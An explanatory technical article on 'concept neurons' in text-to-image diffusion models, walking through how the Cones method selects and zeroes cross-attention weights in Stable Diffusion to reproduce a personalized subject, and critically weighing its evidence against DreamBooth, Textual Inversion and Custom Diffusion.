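# Concept neurons for personalized subjects in text-to-image diffusion models

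## What are a personalized subject, cross-attention and a concept neuron?

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that turns a written prompt into a picture. A concept neuron is a small part of such a network that researchers associate with one particular thing the network can draw, such as a specific cat rather than cats in general. The term comes from *Cones* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2023), which used Stable Diffusion 1.4, an openly available model. The researchers used a few photographs of a cat or a wooden pot to pick out a small share of the model's weights (the numbers a network learns in training). When they set these weights to zero, the model drew that particular cat or pot.

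### From noise to picture

In training, developers add random noise to captioned images and have the network predict the noise. Generation runs the other way. The computer starts from pure noise, the network estimates how much of what it receives is noise, a sampling program removes a portion, and the cycle repeats. Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024), in *Finding NeMo*, give a formula for one step that has the form

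$$x_{t-1} = a_t\,\bigl(x_t - b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, y)\bigr)$$

where $x_t$ is the picture with $t$ steps still to go, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's noise estimate, $\theta$ stands for all its weights and $y$ is the encoded prompt. The numbers $a_t$ and $b_t$ are fixed in advance for each step: $b_t$ sets how much of the estimated noise to take out, and $a_t$ rescales what is left. Liu and colleagues used a faster sampler that needs 50 steps. The same weights serve at every step, so anyone who sets a weight to zero changes all fifty.

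Stable Diffusion does this work on a compressed version of the picture. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues introduced this design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) to save computation. One network compresses an image into a small grid, the model denoises the grid, and another network expands the result. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a 64 by 64 grid with four numbers in each cell, according to *Unsupervised Semantic Correspondence Using Stable Diffusion* (2023). The noise predictor is a U-Net, a network that shrinks the grid in stages to 8 by 8 and then enlarges it again. A separate text encoder splits the prompt into up to 77 tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a list of 768 numbers.

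### How the prompt gets in

In most text-to-image models, as Hintersdorf and colleagues point out, the prompt reaches the noise predictor only through its cross-attention layers. Let $f$ hold the image features, one row for each grid position, and $c$ the text features, one row for each token. A cross-attention layer has three learned matrices, $W^q$, $W^k$ and $W^v$, and computes

$$Q = fW^q,\qquad K = cW^k,\qquad V = cW^v$$

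$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d'}}\right)V$$

with $d'$ the length of a query or key. The query matrix $W^q$ turns each position in the picture into a list of numbers that the layer can compare with the words. The key matrix $W^k$ turns each token into a list of the same length. Multiplying the two gives a score for every pairing of position and token, and the softmax converts the scores at each position into positive shares that add up to one. The value matrix $W^v$ sets what each token contributes, and every position receives a mixture of those contributions in proportion to its shares. In short, the keys govern where in the picture a word has influence, and the values govern what it adds there. Researchers often plot the table of shares as an "attention map", in which each entry, as *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022)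 defines it, is the weight of one token's value at one pixel.

The number in row $i$ and column $j$ of $W^v$ sets how much the $i$-th of a token's 768 coordinates contributes to the $j$-th coordinate of the layer's output. Setting it to zero removes that connection for every token, position and prompt. Setting a number in $W^k$ to zero slightly changes the match scores and therefore the attention map. No single weight in either matrix is specific to one word or to one subject, such as a particular cat.

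Cross-attention layers also differ in what they control. In *P+*, Voynov, Chu and colleagues (2023) fed "green lizard" to the layers that work on coarser grids and "red cube" to those that work on finer ones. Stable Diffusion generated a red lizard, and when they swapped the prompts, it generated a green cube. Shape came mostly from the coarse layers and colour from the fine ones, so reproducing a particular ginger cat's face and colour presumably depends on both.

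### Teaching the model one particular cat

A subject is one particular person, animal, object or place that a user wants the model to draw. A written description is rarely enough. In *An Image is Worth One Word*, Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to describe objects in up to 30 words, well enough for an artist to recreate them. Given these descriptions, the model still missed finer features, such as the colour pattern of a teapot. Personalization replaces the description with photographs of the subject, usually three to five, and a new word that stands for it.

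That word is the identifier, written V\*, and it goes in front of the category, as in "a V\* cat". Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022) found in *DreamBooth* that ordinary words such as "special" work poorly because training has to undo their old meaning first. A random string such as "xxy5syt00" also works poorly because the tokenizer may break it into single letters, which already have strong associations. They therefore picked rare tokens from the tokenizer's vocabulary. Keeping the word "cat" in the prompt lets the model use what it has already learned about how cats look in different poses and lighting.

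The training error has two parts. Ruiz and colleagues introduced it and Liu and colleagues adopted it; "subject loss" is a convenient name for the whole:

$$L = L_{\text{reproduce}} + \lambda L_{\text{preserve}}$$

$$L_{\text{reproduce}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\omega_t\,\lVert \hat{x}_\theta(X_t, t, c_{V*}) - X\rVert^2\right]$$

$$L_{\text{preserve}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\omega_t\,\lVert \hat{x}_\theta(x_t, t, c_{\text{class}}) - x\rVert^2\right]$$

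$X$ is a photograph of the subject, $X_t$ is the same photograph with noise added, and $c_{V*}$ is the encoded prompt "a V\* cat". $\hat{x}_\theta$ is the network's reconstruction of the clean picture. Predicting the clean picture is equivalent to predicting the noise, since either can be computed from the other. The factor $\omega_t$ weights each noise level, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over photographs, noise samples and noise levels. $L_{\text{reproduce}}$ is low when the model can restore the subject from a noisy photograph. $L_{\text{preserve}}$ is the same loss computed on pictures $x$ of other cats with a plain prompt, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two losses.

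Without $L_{\text{preserve}}$, fine-tuning also changes what the model generates for other prompts. In *Multi-Concept Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion*, Kumari, Zhang and colleagues (2022) taught Stable Diffusion the "moongate", a circular garden gate, and the prompt "photo of a moon" then produced images that looked like moongates. To counter this, Ruiz and colleagues use about a thousand category pictures generated by the original model, while Kumari and colleagues use 200 real images whose captions resemble the prompt. In both methods, the loss rewards whatever distinguishes this cat from other cats, but it has no term for where in the network that difference should be stored.

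Three methods from 2022 put it in different places:

- Textual Inversion, by Gal and colleagues, learns a single new word vector and leaves the rest of the model alone.
- DreamBooth, by Ruiz and colleagues, retrains all the layers of the diffusion model.
- Custom Diffusion, by Kumari and colleagues, retrains only $W^k$ and $W^v$ in the cross-attention layers, together with the vector for V\*.

Custom Diffusion's choice of which weights to train matters most for concept neurons, because Liu and colleagues limited their search in the same way. Kumari and colleagues had two reasons for this choice. First, text features enter the U-Net only through the key and value matrices. Second, when they retrained the whole network on a new concept, the cross-attention layers changed the most relative to their size, although they hold only about 5 percent of the parameters. This is decent evidence that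 these layers are a good place to intervene, but weaker evidence about where the network stores a subject, since a large change can also mean that a layer is easy to change.

*Continual Personalization for Diffusion Models* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a now common approach in which users train a separate LoRA (a compact add-on that adjusts the existing weight matrices) for each subject and fuse the LoRAs to put several subjects in one picture.

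### How many weights are there to choose from?

The pool of cross-attention key and value weights in Stable Diffusion 1.4 is easy to count. Voynov and colleagues list 16 cross-attention layers, and the configuration file that Hugging Face hosts gives their widths, meaning the number of outputs each key or value matrix has. (The file belongs to version 1.2, but CompVis, the group that publishes the weights, trained each version onward from the one before.)

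| Grid size | Layers | Width of each | Sum of widths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 5 | 320 | 1,600 |
| 32 × 32 | 5 | 640 | 3,200 |
| 16 × 16 | 5 | 1,280 | 6,400 |
| 8 × 8 | 1 | 1,280 | 1,280 |
| All | 16 | | 12,480 |

Every output has one weight for each of the 768 text coordinates, and each layer has both a key and a value matrix:

$$12{,}480 \times 768 \times 2 = 19{,}169{,}280$$

That is about 19.2 million weights. At four bytes each, they take up about 77 megabytes, close to the 75 megabytes that Kumari and colleagues report for a stored Custom Diffusion model. *Towards Open-Vocabulary Industrial Defect Understanding with a Large-Scale Multimodal Dataset* (2025) gives about 860 million parameters for the whole U-Net in the closely related version 1.5, so these weights are a little over 2 percent of the total.

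One detail in *Cones* seems inconsistent with this count of 19.2 million weights. The only layer that Liu and colleagues name is labelled "attn1", but *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) lists the cross-attention layers of models in this family under "attn2". In that naming scheme, "attn1" is self-attention, where positions in the picture attend to one another and the text plays no direct part. If the search also covered those layers, the pool was nearer 44 million weights. Liu and colleagues say they follow Custom Diffusion's setting, which suggests 19.2 million, but that figure is best read as the number of weights in the cross-attention layers and only probably as the number they searched.

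### Three things called a neuron

Liu and colleagues use "neuron" to mean a single one of those 19 million weights. A weight counts as a concept neuron for a subject if shrinking it towards zero lowers the subject loss, which they check with gradients. Liao and colleagues also call single key and value weights neurons, but they retrain the ones they select instead of deleting them.

Most other researchers use "neuron" to mean an output unit of a layer. A unit has an activation, a number that changes with the input, so one can study what makes it respond, which isn't possible for a weight because it stays the same whatever the prompt. Hintersdorf and colleagues study units in the value layers and switch one off by setting its output to zero, which has the same effect as deleting all 768 weights that feed it. The cross-attention layers have 12,480 value units and as many key units. Counts of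 "neurons" can differ between studies by a factor of several hundred solely because one study counts weights and another counts units.

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that researchers train to rewrite a layer's activations using a few active entries from a large dictionary. These entries, called features, are directions that may each span many units. No single weight or unit in the original model corresponds to a feature, although people sometimes speak of features as if they were neurons.

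Liu and colleagues took the phrase "concept neuron" from research on the human medial temporal lobe, a region deep in the side of the brain where some nerve cells fire preferentially in response to a particular concept. (The short name "Cones" also refers to the cone cells of the retina.) The biological comparison fits the single weight worst of all, because a concept neuron in Stable Diffusion can't fire, and the subject appears when someone removes it.

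### Enough to produce it, or needed to produce it?

If a corridor lamp has a switch at each end of the corridor, flipping either one is enough to light the lamp, so neither switch is necessary. The fuse is necessary, because the switches don't work without it, but fitting a fuse isn't enough to light the lamp. The switches and the fuse affect whether the lamp is lit, but none of them produces the light.

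A set of weights or units is sufficient if changing it alone makes the subject appear, and necessary if the model can no longer produce the subject without it. Liu and colleagues look for a sufficient set, neurons for which "changes in them alone is enough" to render the subject in new settings. *SCNS*, a later personalization method, likewise aims for a "minimal yet sufficient set" of concept neurons.

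Many different sets of parameters are sufficient to produce the subject. Textual Inversion changes one word vector, which is 768 numbers in Stable Diffusion 1.4, and produces a recognizable version of the subject without changing any cross-attention weights. The likeness is weaker than DreamBooth's. On a standard measure of image similarity, Ruiz and colleagues scored Textual Inversion at 0.569 and DreamBooth at 0.668, compared with 0.774 for real photographs of the same subjects. Since training can produce the cat by changing a word vector, the key and value matrices or the entire network, success with any one of these methods is weak evidence of where in the model the cat is represented.

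Testing whether a unit is necessary for a behavior requires switching it off, but even this doesn't show that the unit produces the behavior by itself. Hintersdorf and colleagues stopped Stable Diffusion from copying certain training images by switching off a few value units. They cautioned that those units trigger the copying while other parts of the U-Net carry it out.

Liu and colleagues asked whether diffusion models encode different subjects separately, each with its own neurons. The main rival view is superposition, in which many concepts share the same units and weights as overlapping patterns. So when zeroing a small set of weights makes one particular cat appear, the cat may be stored in those weights, or zeroing them may be just one of many ways to make a shared network draw it.

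## How does Cones find a subject's concept neurons?

Liu and colleagues look for weights that hinder the model from drawing the subject. They start with the unmodified model and a few photographs of the subject, such as a cat, and estimate for each key and value weight whether moving it towards zero would lower the subject loss $L$. They took the idea from functional magnetic resonance imaging, in which researchers present a stimulus and look for small changes in blood flow in the brain. Here the photographs are the stimulus, and gradients take the place of blood flow.

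### The test for a single weight

Take one weight $\theta$ and multiply it by a number $\alpha$ slightly below 1. The weight moves by $-(1-\alpha)\theta$, and for a small move the loss changes by that distance times the slope:

$$L(\alpha\theta) - L(\theta) \approx -(1-\alpha)\,\theta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}$$

Since $1-\alpha$ is positive, the loss falls when the score, $s = \theta\,\partial L/\partial\theta$, is positive. A positive score means that moving the weight slightly toward zero lowers the loss, either because the weight is positive and the loss rises with it, or because the weight is negative and the loss falls as the weight rises.

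The score measures the effect of a percentage change, so larger weights score higher for the same slope. A weight of 0.001 matches the score of a weight of 0.5 only if its slope is 500 times as steep. Liu and colleagues exclude scaling weights up because a weight can grow without limit but shrink only to zero.

Their Theorem 3.1 turns the test into a definition, under which a weight is a concept neuron if and only if its score is positive. The theorem adds that the drop in the loss is proportional to the square of the score. This seems to clash with the formula above, where the drop is proportional to the score itself. The explanation is that Liu and colleagues don't shrink every weight by the same percentage. They set $1-\alpha = \rho s$, where $\rho$ is a small positive constant, and substituting this gives

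$$L(\alpha\theta) - L(\theta) \approx -\rho s^2$$

The drop in loss grows with the square of the score $s$ because a weight with twice the score shrinks by twice as much, and each percent of shrinkage lowers the loss by twice as much. If every weight shrank by 1 percent instead, doubling the score would only double the drop. Because the step is proportional to the score, the loss also falls when $s$ is negative, but then $\alpha$ is above 1 and the weight grows. The square therefore describes a step of gradient descent, and only the sign of $s$ determines whether a weight should shrink or grow.

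### A small reduction is not the same as zero

The theorem is about reducing a weight slightly, while Cones sets it to zero. Suppose a weight is 0.5, the slope of the loss there is 0.2, and the curvature (the rate at which the slope itself changes) is 1.0. The score is 0.1, so the weight passes. For a move of size $\delta$ the loss changes by $0.2\,\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\delta^2$:

| Weight reduced to | Effect of slope | Effect of curvature | Change in loss |
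|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | −0.01 | +0.00125 | −0.00875 |
| 0.3 | −0.04 | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| 0.1 | −0.08 | +0.08 | 0 |
| 0 | −0.1 | +0.125 | +0.025 |

Cutting this weight by 10 percent lowers the loss, and the best value is 0.3. Below 0.1, the loss is higher than it was at the start, so setting the weight to zero raises the loss even though it qualifies as a concept neuron under the theorem.

Weights that each pass the test alone may not improve the likeness when switched off together. For example, two weights might both suppress the ginger in a cat's fur, so that removing either one improves the likeness but removing both makes the cat too orange. The theorem does not cover such pairs. *SCNS* instead treats selection as an optimization over whole sets with diminishing returns, in which the value of adding a weight depends on the weights already in the set.

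### Algorithm 1: adding up scores along a path

Liu and colleagues respond to the first problem by computing the score at several values of the weight. In the simplest version they describe, they pick $K$ values between zero and $\theta$, add up the scores at those values, and accept the weight if the sum exceeds a threshold $\tau$.

In the example, with six evenly spaced values from 0.5 down to 0, this gives scores of 0.1, 0.04, 0, −0.02, −0.02 and 0, which add up to 0.1. The sum would have been 0.6 if the score had stayed at its starting value, so the check removes most of this weight's total. A threshold above 0.1 would reject the weight, but a lower one would still accept it even though switching it off raises the loss. This is because each score multiplies the slope by the weight's current value, so the slopes measured when the weight is near zero, which are the most unfavourable here,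 count least.

Algorithm 1 replaces the evenly spaced values with a path that depends on the scores, and it handles all the weights in parallel:

1. Start from the pretrained weights.
2. Compute the gradient of the subject loss and, from it, every weight's score $s$.
3. Multiply each weight by $1-\rho s$, so that weights with positive scores shrink and weights with negative scores grow.
4. Repeat from the new values, adding up each weight's scores into a total, $M_p$.
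5. Output a mask with a 0 for every weight whose total exceeds $\tau$ and a 1 for every other weight.

To draw the subject, Liu and colleagues multiply the original weights by this mask. They discard the altered weights from the path.

The steps are short where the score is close to zero, so the path samples more densely where the sign is in doubt. Liu and colleagues argue that this makes the selection more cautious, since a weight that spends many steps in such a region tends to miss the threshold. The argument has some merit, because a weight whose score soon fades accumulates a small total. But the path can also miss negative scores entirely, as it does in the example. The weight starts at 0.5, shrinks towards 0.3, where the slope is zero, and settles there. It never reaches the values below 0.3, where the score is negative, so every score in the total is positive. The evenly spaced version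 does sample values below 0.3.

### Algorithm A2: the version used in practice

In their experiments Liu and colleagues use a faster variant, Algorithm A2. They attach a multiplier $\xi$ to every weight, start all the multipliers at 1, and run ordinary gradient descent on the multipliers while the weights themselves stay fixed. By the chain rule, the slope of the loss with respect to a multiplier is

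$$\frac{\partial L(\xi\theta)}{\partial \xi} = \theta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial(\xi\theta)}$$

At $\xi = 1$ this is exactly the score. Each step lowers the multiplier by the learning rate $\rho$ times this slope, so the multiplier keeps the running total by itself. After $K$ steps

$$M_p = \frac{1-\xi_K}{\rho}, \qquad M_p > \tau \iff \xi_K < 1-\rho\tau$$

In practice, a concept neuron is a weight whose multiplier has fallen below a cut-off. This procedure only approximates Algorithm 1, because A2 multiplies each slope by the original weight, while Algorithm 1 uses the current weight. The difference is small as long as the multipliers stay near 1.

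The multipliers stay near 1. For a single subject, Liu and colleagues run 1,000 steps with two images per batch and a learning rate of 0.00004 after scaling for batch size. Under plain gradient descent, the multiplier in the example would end at about 0.996, reducing the weight from 0.5 to 0.498. The best value was 0.3, and the harm began below 0.1.

Liu and colleagues don't name their optimizer, and the choice affects what the threshold measures. Many training scripts use Adam, which rescales the gradients so that each step is roughly as large as the learning rate. The script in *Custom Diffusion*, a guide in Hugging Face's documentation for its Diffusers library, has options for Adam's settings. With Adam, a multiplier could fall by about 0.04 over 1,000 steps, leaving the example weight at 0.48. Adam also seems likelier because one weight among 19 million will usually have a tiny score,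 so plain gradient descent at this learning rate would hardly move its multiplier. But Adam's rescaling largely cancels the size of the score. If Adam was used, the multipliers that fall furthest belong to weights whose scores are positive in batch after batch, and $\tau$ selects weights more for the consistency of their benefit than for its size.

A single gradient would be a poor guide because each batch holds two images with random noise added, so a weight's score can easily be positive in one batch and negative in the next. Using a thousand gradients averages out much of this fluctuation. All the multipliers are also updated together, so the later gradients reflect some of the interactions between weights that the theorem leaves out.

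The 1,000 steps move the multipliers by a few percent at most under either optimizer, unless the scores are very large. The mask then sets every multiplier below the cut-off to 0 and returns all the others to 1, including those that had grown. The search doesn't test this final change, and no calculation guarantees that it lowers the loss. The evidence for zeroing has to come from the generated pictures, and Liu and colleagues report that the subject does appear in them.

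### The threshold does most of the selecting

By the theorem's definition, millions of weights would be concept neurons for any subject. The sign of a weight is unrelated to the sign of its slope on a few photographs of a cat or a shoe, so about half of all weights should have positive scores for either subject. That is about 9.6 million of the 19.2 million weights in the cross-attention layers.

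Yet Liu and colleagues' masks switch off an average of only 1.32 percent of the weights for one subject, with a spread of 0.29 percentage points. That is roughly 250,000 weights if the search covered the cross-attention layers. The threshold therefore rejects about 97 percent of the weights that pass the sign test.

This makes $\tau$ the most important number in the method, and Liu and colleagues give no value for it. The spread in the percentages suggests that they didn't take a fixed share of the highest totals. It is hard to know whether 1.32 percent reflects a natural gap between weights that matter for the cat and weights that don't, or a convenient cutoff in a smooth distribution. A lower $\tau$ would give the same cat more concept neurons. The size of the set depends on the threshold, the learning rate and the number of steps, as well as on the model and the photographs.

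Later researchers who use the term "concept neuron" define it differently. Liao and colleagues start with key and value weights that respond strongly to the personalization objective, and find that a large portion of them serve image generation in general. They identify these "general neurons" with a varied set of calibration prompts and exclude them. Cones doesn't filter this way and relies on $L_{\text{preserve}}$, the part of the subject loss computed on other cats, to preserve the model's general abilities. In *Efficient bias mitigation in T2I diffusion models using Concept Graphs* (2026), a weight is a concept neuron if changing it measurably changes how well the model's pictures match the concept, as scored by CLIP, a network that compares images with text. That definition would include a weight whose removal makes the concept fade, which is close to the opposite of what Cones looks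 for. Counts of concept neurons from these methods therefore can't be compared with each other.

### In what sense is there no training?

Cones uses 1,000 steps of gradient descent to find the neurons, which is hard to reconcile with how Liu and colleagues describe it. They say their default method switches the neurons off "directly without training", and their introduction says "a few gradient computations" are enough to find them. In the same experiments, they trained DreamBooth for 800 steps, Custom Diffusion for 600, and Textual Inversion for 5,000.

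The claim is true in a narrow sense. Each weight in the finished model either keeps its original value or becomes zero. Once the mask exists, the model needs no further tuning, and a user needs to store only a list of positions. But gradient descent on the photographs learns the mask, just as it learns the weights in Custom Diffusion. The search adjusts one multiplier for every weight in its pool, so during those 1,000 steps it has about as much freedom as a method that retrains the same layers. Rounding each multiplier to 0 or 1 at the end removes most of that freedom.

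Cones searches millions of weights, guided by photographs of the cat, so it is not very surprising that it can find a combination that reproduces the cat. It would be more surprising if the untouched model already had neurons dedicated to a cat it had never seen.

### Which layers does the search cover?

Liu and colleagues limit the search to the "K-V attention layers", following Custom Diffusion. In that method, Kumari and colleagues train only the matrices that turn the prompt into keys and values, so the search probably covers the 19.2 million cross-attention weights.

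Liu and colleagues illustrate the masks for a cat and a wooden pot with a value matrix labeled "attn1", which points to self-attention rather than cross-attention. The label follows the format of the Diffusers library. In Hugging Face's code for Custom Diffusion, the "attn1" layers receive no text input, and the script leaves their weights unchanged. *Transformer for Stable Diffusion U-Net*, an annotated version of the model's code, uses the same naming.

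That annotated code also suggests how a mix-up could happen. Both layers are instances of the same class, "CrossAttention", and the self-attention layer receives image features in place of the text. A programmer who selected layers by class name would collect both kinds. This is a guess, and a labelling error in the figure would explain the discrepancy just as well. The abstract of the version that Liu and colleagues published at ICML, a machine learning conference, doesn't mention any layers. The team's next method, ali-vilab's *Cones 2* (2023), doesn't help either, because it drops neuron masks. It instead fine-tunes the text encoder and stores each subject as a 5-kilobyte change to a word's embedding.

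The file sizes provide an independent but inconclusive check. Liu and colleagues report that the list of positions for one subject takes up 1.43 megabytes on average. At four bytes per position, the usual size of an integer, that is about 360,000 positions. If these make up 1.32 percent of the pool, the pool has about 27 million weights. The figures for three and four subjects also give about 27 million, but those for two subjects give 35 million. The cross-attention layers have 19.2 million key and value weights and the self-attention layers have 24.8 million, for a total of 44 million. None of these counts fits the estimates well, and a different file format would change the estimates.

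Cross-attention remains the best reading of the label, though it is far from certain. The dimensions of the original mask files would settle the question, because in the part of the network that the label refers to, a self-attention value matrix is 640 by 640, while a cross-attention value matrix has 768 text coordinates along one side.

Masking a weight has a different effect in cross-attention than in self-attention. Cross-attention weights act on the words of the prompt, so masking them changes how the model translates "V\* cat" into image features. Self-attention weights act on the developing image after earlier layers have mixed in the words, so masking them would change how parts of the image influence one another. Cones applies the same threshold to key and value weights, although these also differ within cross-attention. When Hintersdorf and colleagues switched off whole layers one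 at a time, losing a value layer only slightly weakened the match between image and prompt, while losing certain key layers weakened it substantially.

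## Does switching off one subject's neurons make the subject appear?

Switching off a subject's concept neurons makes the subject appear about as reliably as retraining the model does. Liu and colleagues show Stable Diffusion 1.4 drawing a plush tortoise, among other subjects, in new scenes after they set the subject's concept neurons to zero. For each method they compared, they generated 20 pictures and printed the best two, so the examples show that the effect exists but not how often it occurs.

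### Likeness scores and votes

For a better estimate, Liu and colleagues used 20 prompts per subject and generated 50 images per prompt, for a total of 1,000 images per subject. They scored the images with CLIP, which turns an image or a sentence into a list of numbers that can be compared by direction (a score of 1 means the same direction). They compared the images with the prompt, leaving out the identifier, and with the photographs of the subject. They also ran a user study in which 50 people picked the method that best matched the prompt and the one that best matched the photographs.

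| Method | CLIP, prompt | CLIP, photographs | Votes, prompt | Votes, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual Inversion | 0.312 | 0.744 | 18.83% | 26.17% |
| DreamBooth | 0.344 | 0.731 | 26.17% | 28.00% |
| Custom Diffusion | 0.352 | 0.722 | 26.83% | 20.67% |
| Cones | 0.361 | 0.725 | 28.17% | 25.17% |

Cones follows the prompt best and ranks third of four on likeness. The gaps are small, and Liu and colleagues give no error bars for them. The likeness score is also unreliable by itself. Textual Inversion scores highest on it here, although Ruiz and colleagues, using another measure, found it well behind DreamBooth. A picture that copies the pose and background of the photographs gets a high likeness score even if it ignores the prompt, and Textual Inversion has the lowest prompt score. Liu and colleagues also warn that methods can easily overfit this measure.

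The table also has no row for the unmodified model. Any cat somewhat resembles a particular cat, so it is hard to tell how much of the 0.725 comes from switching off the weights. The comparison with DreamBooth and Custom Diffusion helps, since both methods are known to work and Cones scores about the same.

The votes can't distinguish the methods much further. The single-subject part of the study used three subjects with four prompts each, and the percentages correspond to 600 votes per question. Cones beat Custom Diffusion by 8 votes on matching the prompt and lost to DreamBooth by 17 on likeness to the subject. Gaps of around 17 votes would be common even if people had no preference.

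Voters also saw only the best two of the 50 images each method produced for each prompt. A method that succeeded in just one image out of ten would still have at least two successes in a batch of 50 about 97 percent of the time. The votes therefore compare the methods at their best. That is reasonable for a tool whose users will throw away bad images, but the votes are weak evidence of how reliably switching off the weights produces the subject.

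### A rerun by the same group

*Cones 2*, by largely the same group of researchers (ali-vilab), provides better evidence on reliability. It reran the original method on a different model, Stable Diffusion 2.1-base, using 15 subjects (five pets, eight objects and two scenes) and 1,200 training steps per subject. In the user study, 25 people answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the image contained the customized cat, with reference photographs alongside. They scored all 80 images from each method, covering four subjects, four prompts and five random seeds, so nobody had picked out the best ones first.

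| Method | CLIP, prompt | CLIP, photographs | "Yes", prompt | "Yes", subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamBooth | 0.314 | 0.727 | 71.35% | 71.50% |
| Custom Diffusion | 0.327 | 0.721 | 76.85% | 67.60% |
| Cones | 0.331 | 0.722 | 76.85% | 69.60% |

For Cones, about 70 percent of the answers were "yes", meaning that the subject was in the image. This is the closest thing to a reported success rate for the method, and the rates for the two retraining methods are within two points of it. With only 80 images per method, that difference is too small to rank the three. Some of the "yes" answers may also have been for a cat that only looked similar, and a comparison set of images from the unmodified model would have shown how many.

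The methods rank in the same order by CLIP score as in the first experiment, with Cones first for matching the prompt and between the other two for likeness to the subject. So the effect carries over to a second base model and new subjects, at least in tests run by the method's inventors.

### The identifier's attention map

Liu and colleagues also plotted the attention map of each word in a prompt before and after switching off a subject's neurons. Afterwards, the subject's outline appeared in the map for the identifier V\*, and the subject appeared in the finished picture. This rare word now influences the region where the subject is, so it has begun to function as a name.

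The map doesn't show whether the neurons redirect the attention, which then produces the cat, or whether the cat starts to form first and changes the attention. Attention scores depend on the developing picture as well as on the words, so if a cat is already taking shape, the queries change and its outline can show up in the maps of related words. Maps from the earliest steps, when the picture is still mostly noise, would help to distinguish the two explanations. Switching off only the key weights in the set and then only the value weights would also help, because a value weight can't alter the attention map of its own layer, only those of later layers and steps.

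An outline also shows where a word has influence, but not what it contributes. The map for this ginger cat could look much like the map for any other cat in the same position.

Another set of pictures is better evidence of whether the effect is tied to the identifier. After teaching the model one particular teddy bear, Liu and colleagues asked for a "photo of a teddybear" without V\*. Custom Diffusion's bears kept some traits of the bear in the photographs, while those from Cones were more varied and closer to the original model's output. This is a little surprising, since a weight set to zero is zero for every prompt. It suggests that $L_{\text{preserve}}$, the part of the subject loss that protects the rest of the category, works as intended. But there are only a handful of these pictures, and the paper doesn't report a score for this comparison.

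### How precise do the changes have to be?

Setting a weight to zero is a crude change, so Liu and colleagues compared it with finer ones. They trained the same selected weights on the subject loss, with all the others frozen, at three levels of precision: 32-bit numbers (about seven significant digits), 16-bit numbers (about three) and numbers restricted to four values. All three versions gave pictures similar to those from setting the selected weights to zero with no further training.

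This answers the concern that the search never tests the effect of setting values to zero. Once the search has chosen the positions, setting them to zero seems to work about as well as using carefully trained values. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that concept neurons control the subject robustly.

I would be easy to conclude that the neurons are natural on/off switches for the cat, but the list of positions can itself hold a great deal of information. Choosing a share $p$ of $N$ weights can encode up to about

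$$N\left[-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)\right]$$

bits. For 1.32 percent of 19.2 million weights, that is about 1.9 million bits. The word vector that Textual Inversion learns takes up about 25,000. Four photographs, in the compressed form that Stable Diffusion works on, come to 65,536 numbers, so the mask has room for all four at nearly 30 bits per number. Nothing suggests that the search uses this capacity to the full or copies the photographs in this way. But a mask with that much room doesn't need to find switches that were already there, because the choice of positions can carry the description of the cat.

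All four versions also use the same positions, so the test can't tell whether other positions would have served as well.

### How large is one subject's set?

The average set contains 1.32 percent of the weights. That is about 250,000 weights if the search covered only cross-attention, and sets within one spread of the average then range from roughly 200,000 to 310,000. Liu and colleagues describe the percentage as a share of "all the neurons of the attention layers". If those layers include self-attention, the average set has about 580,000 weights.

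Either number is large for something called a small cluster of neurons. If spread evenly over the cross-attention layers, 1.32 percent would be about 10 of the 768 weights that feed each output unit. Switching off one subject's set may therefore be closer to thinning out connections nearly everywhere than to removing a few parts of the network. We would need the actual spread over layers and units to tell, but Liu and colleagues illustrate the mask for only one layer.

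The list of positions takes 1.43 megabytes, compared with 72 megabytes for Custom Diffusion and 3.3 gigabytes for DreamBooth, which is a real saving for anyone who keeps many subjects. The comparison leaves out Textual Inversion, whose 768 numbers need about 3 kilobytes. The rerun by ali-vilab adds no evidence about storage. It reports exactly the same 1.43 ± 0.34 megabytes for a different model and different subjects, so ali-vilab probably copied the figure from the first paper.

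### Has anyone else repeated the result?

As of December 2026, no independent group appears to have published a replication of single-subject Cones. The preprint links to public code, so lack of access to the method is unlikely to be the main reason.

Liao and colleagues, whose work is the closest follow-up, credit Cones as the first use of neuron selection for customizing text-to-image models. They don't test it, though, and they rely on *Cones 2* when they criticize how much training it needs and how often it succeeds with several subjects. Their method retrains weights, so its success doesn't show that setting them to zero works.

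Newer image generators pose a further problem for *Cones*, which relies on key and value weights that act only on the prompt. *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes a shift to models that join text tokens and image patches into one sequence and let them attend to one another. As the text features pass through the layers of such a model, they pick up information about the developing picture. Researchers could still look for key and value weights to switch off, but those weights would no longer act on the prompt alone.

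No one appears to have published a test of Cones on these models either. The nearest work is *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (Zarei, Basu and colleagues, 2025), which studied three newer generators, including FLUX, which has this kind of shared attention. Zarei and colleagues looked for the blocks (groups of layers) where a phrase such as "Albert Einstein" contributes most to the image, then gave those blocks a neutral prompt to see whether Einstein disappeared. In FLUX, this worked much better for celebrities and copyrighted characters than for animals, knowledge of which seems to be spread over more of the network. They also taught models new subjects by retraining only the selected blocks, which gave better results than retraining the whole model. This makes it plausible that changing a limited part of a newer model is enough to personalize it. But a whole block is a far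 coarser target than a scattered set of single weights, and retraining it is different from switching weights off.

### The missing controls

The preprint of *Cones* reports no results for sets of the same size chosen in some other way. The simplest such control would be to switch off 250,000 random weights. That would most likely give an ordinary cat, perhaps a slightly worse one, so I expect Cones would pass. The test is easy to pass, but passing it would rule out the possibility that any disturbance of this size pushes the model toward the photographs.

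Liao and colleagues did run a random control for their own method, which retrains about 5 percent of the cross-attention weights together with the identifier's word vector. Retraining their selected weights scored 74.88 out of 100 for likeness to the subject and 76.95 for matching the prompt. Retraining an equal number of random weights scored 73.15 and 73.30, barely above the 72.76 and 72.69 of Textual Inversion, which trains only the word vector. So the choice of weights matters for retraining, though the difference in likeness is under two points.

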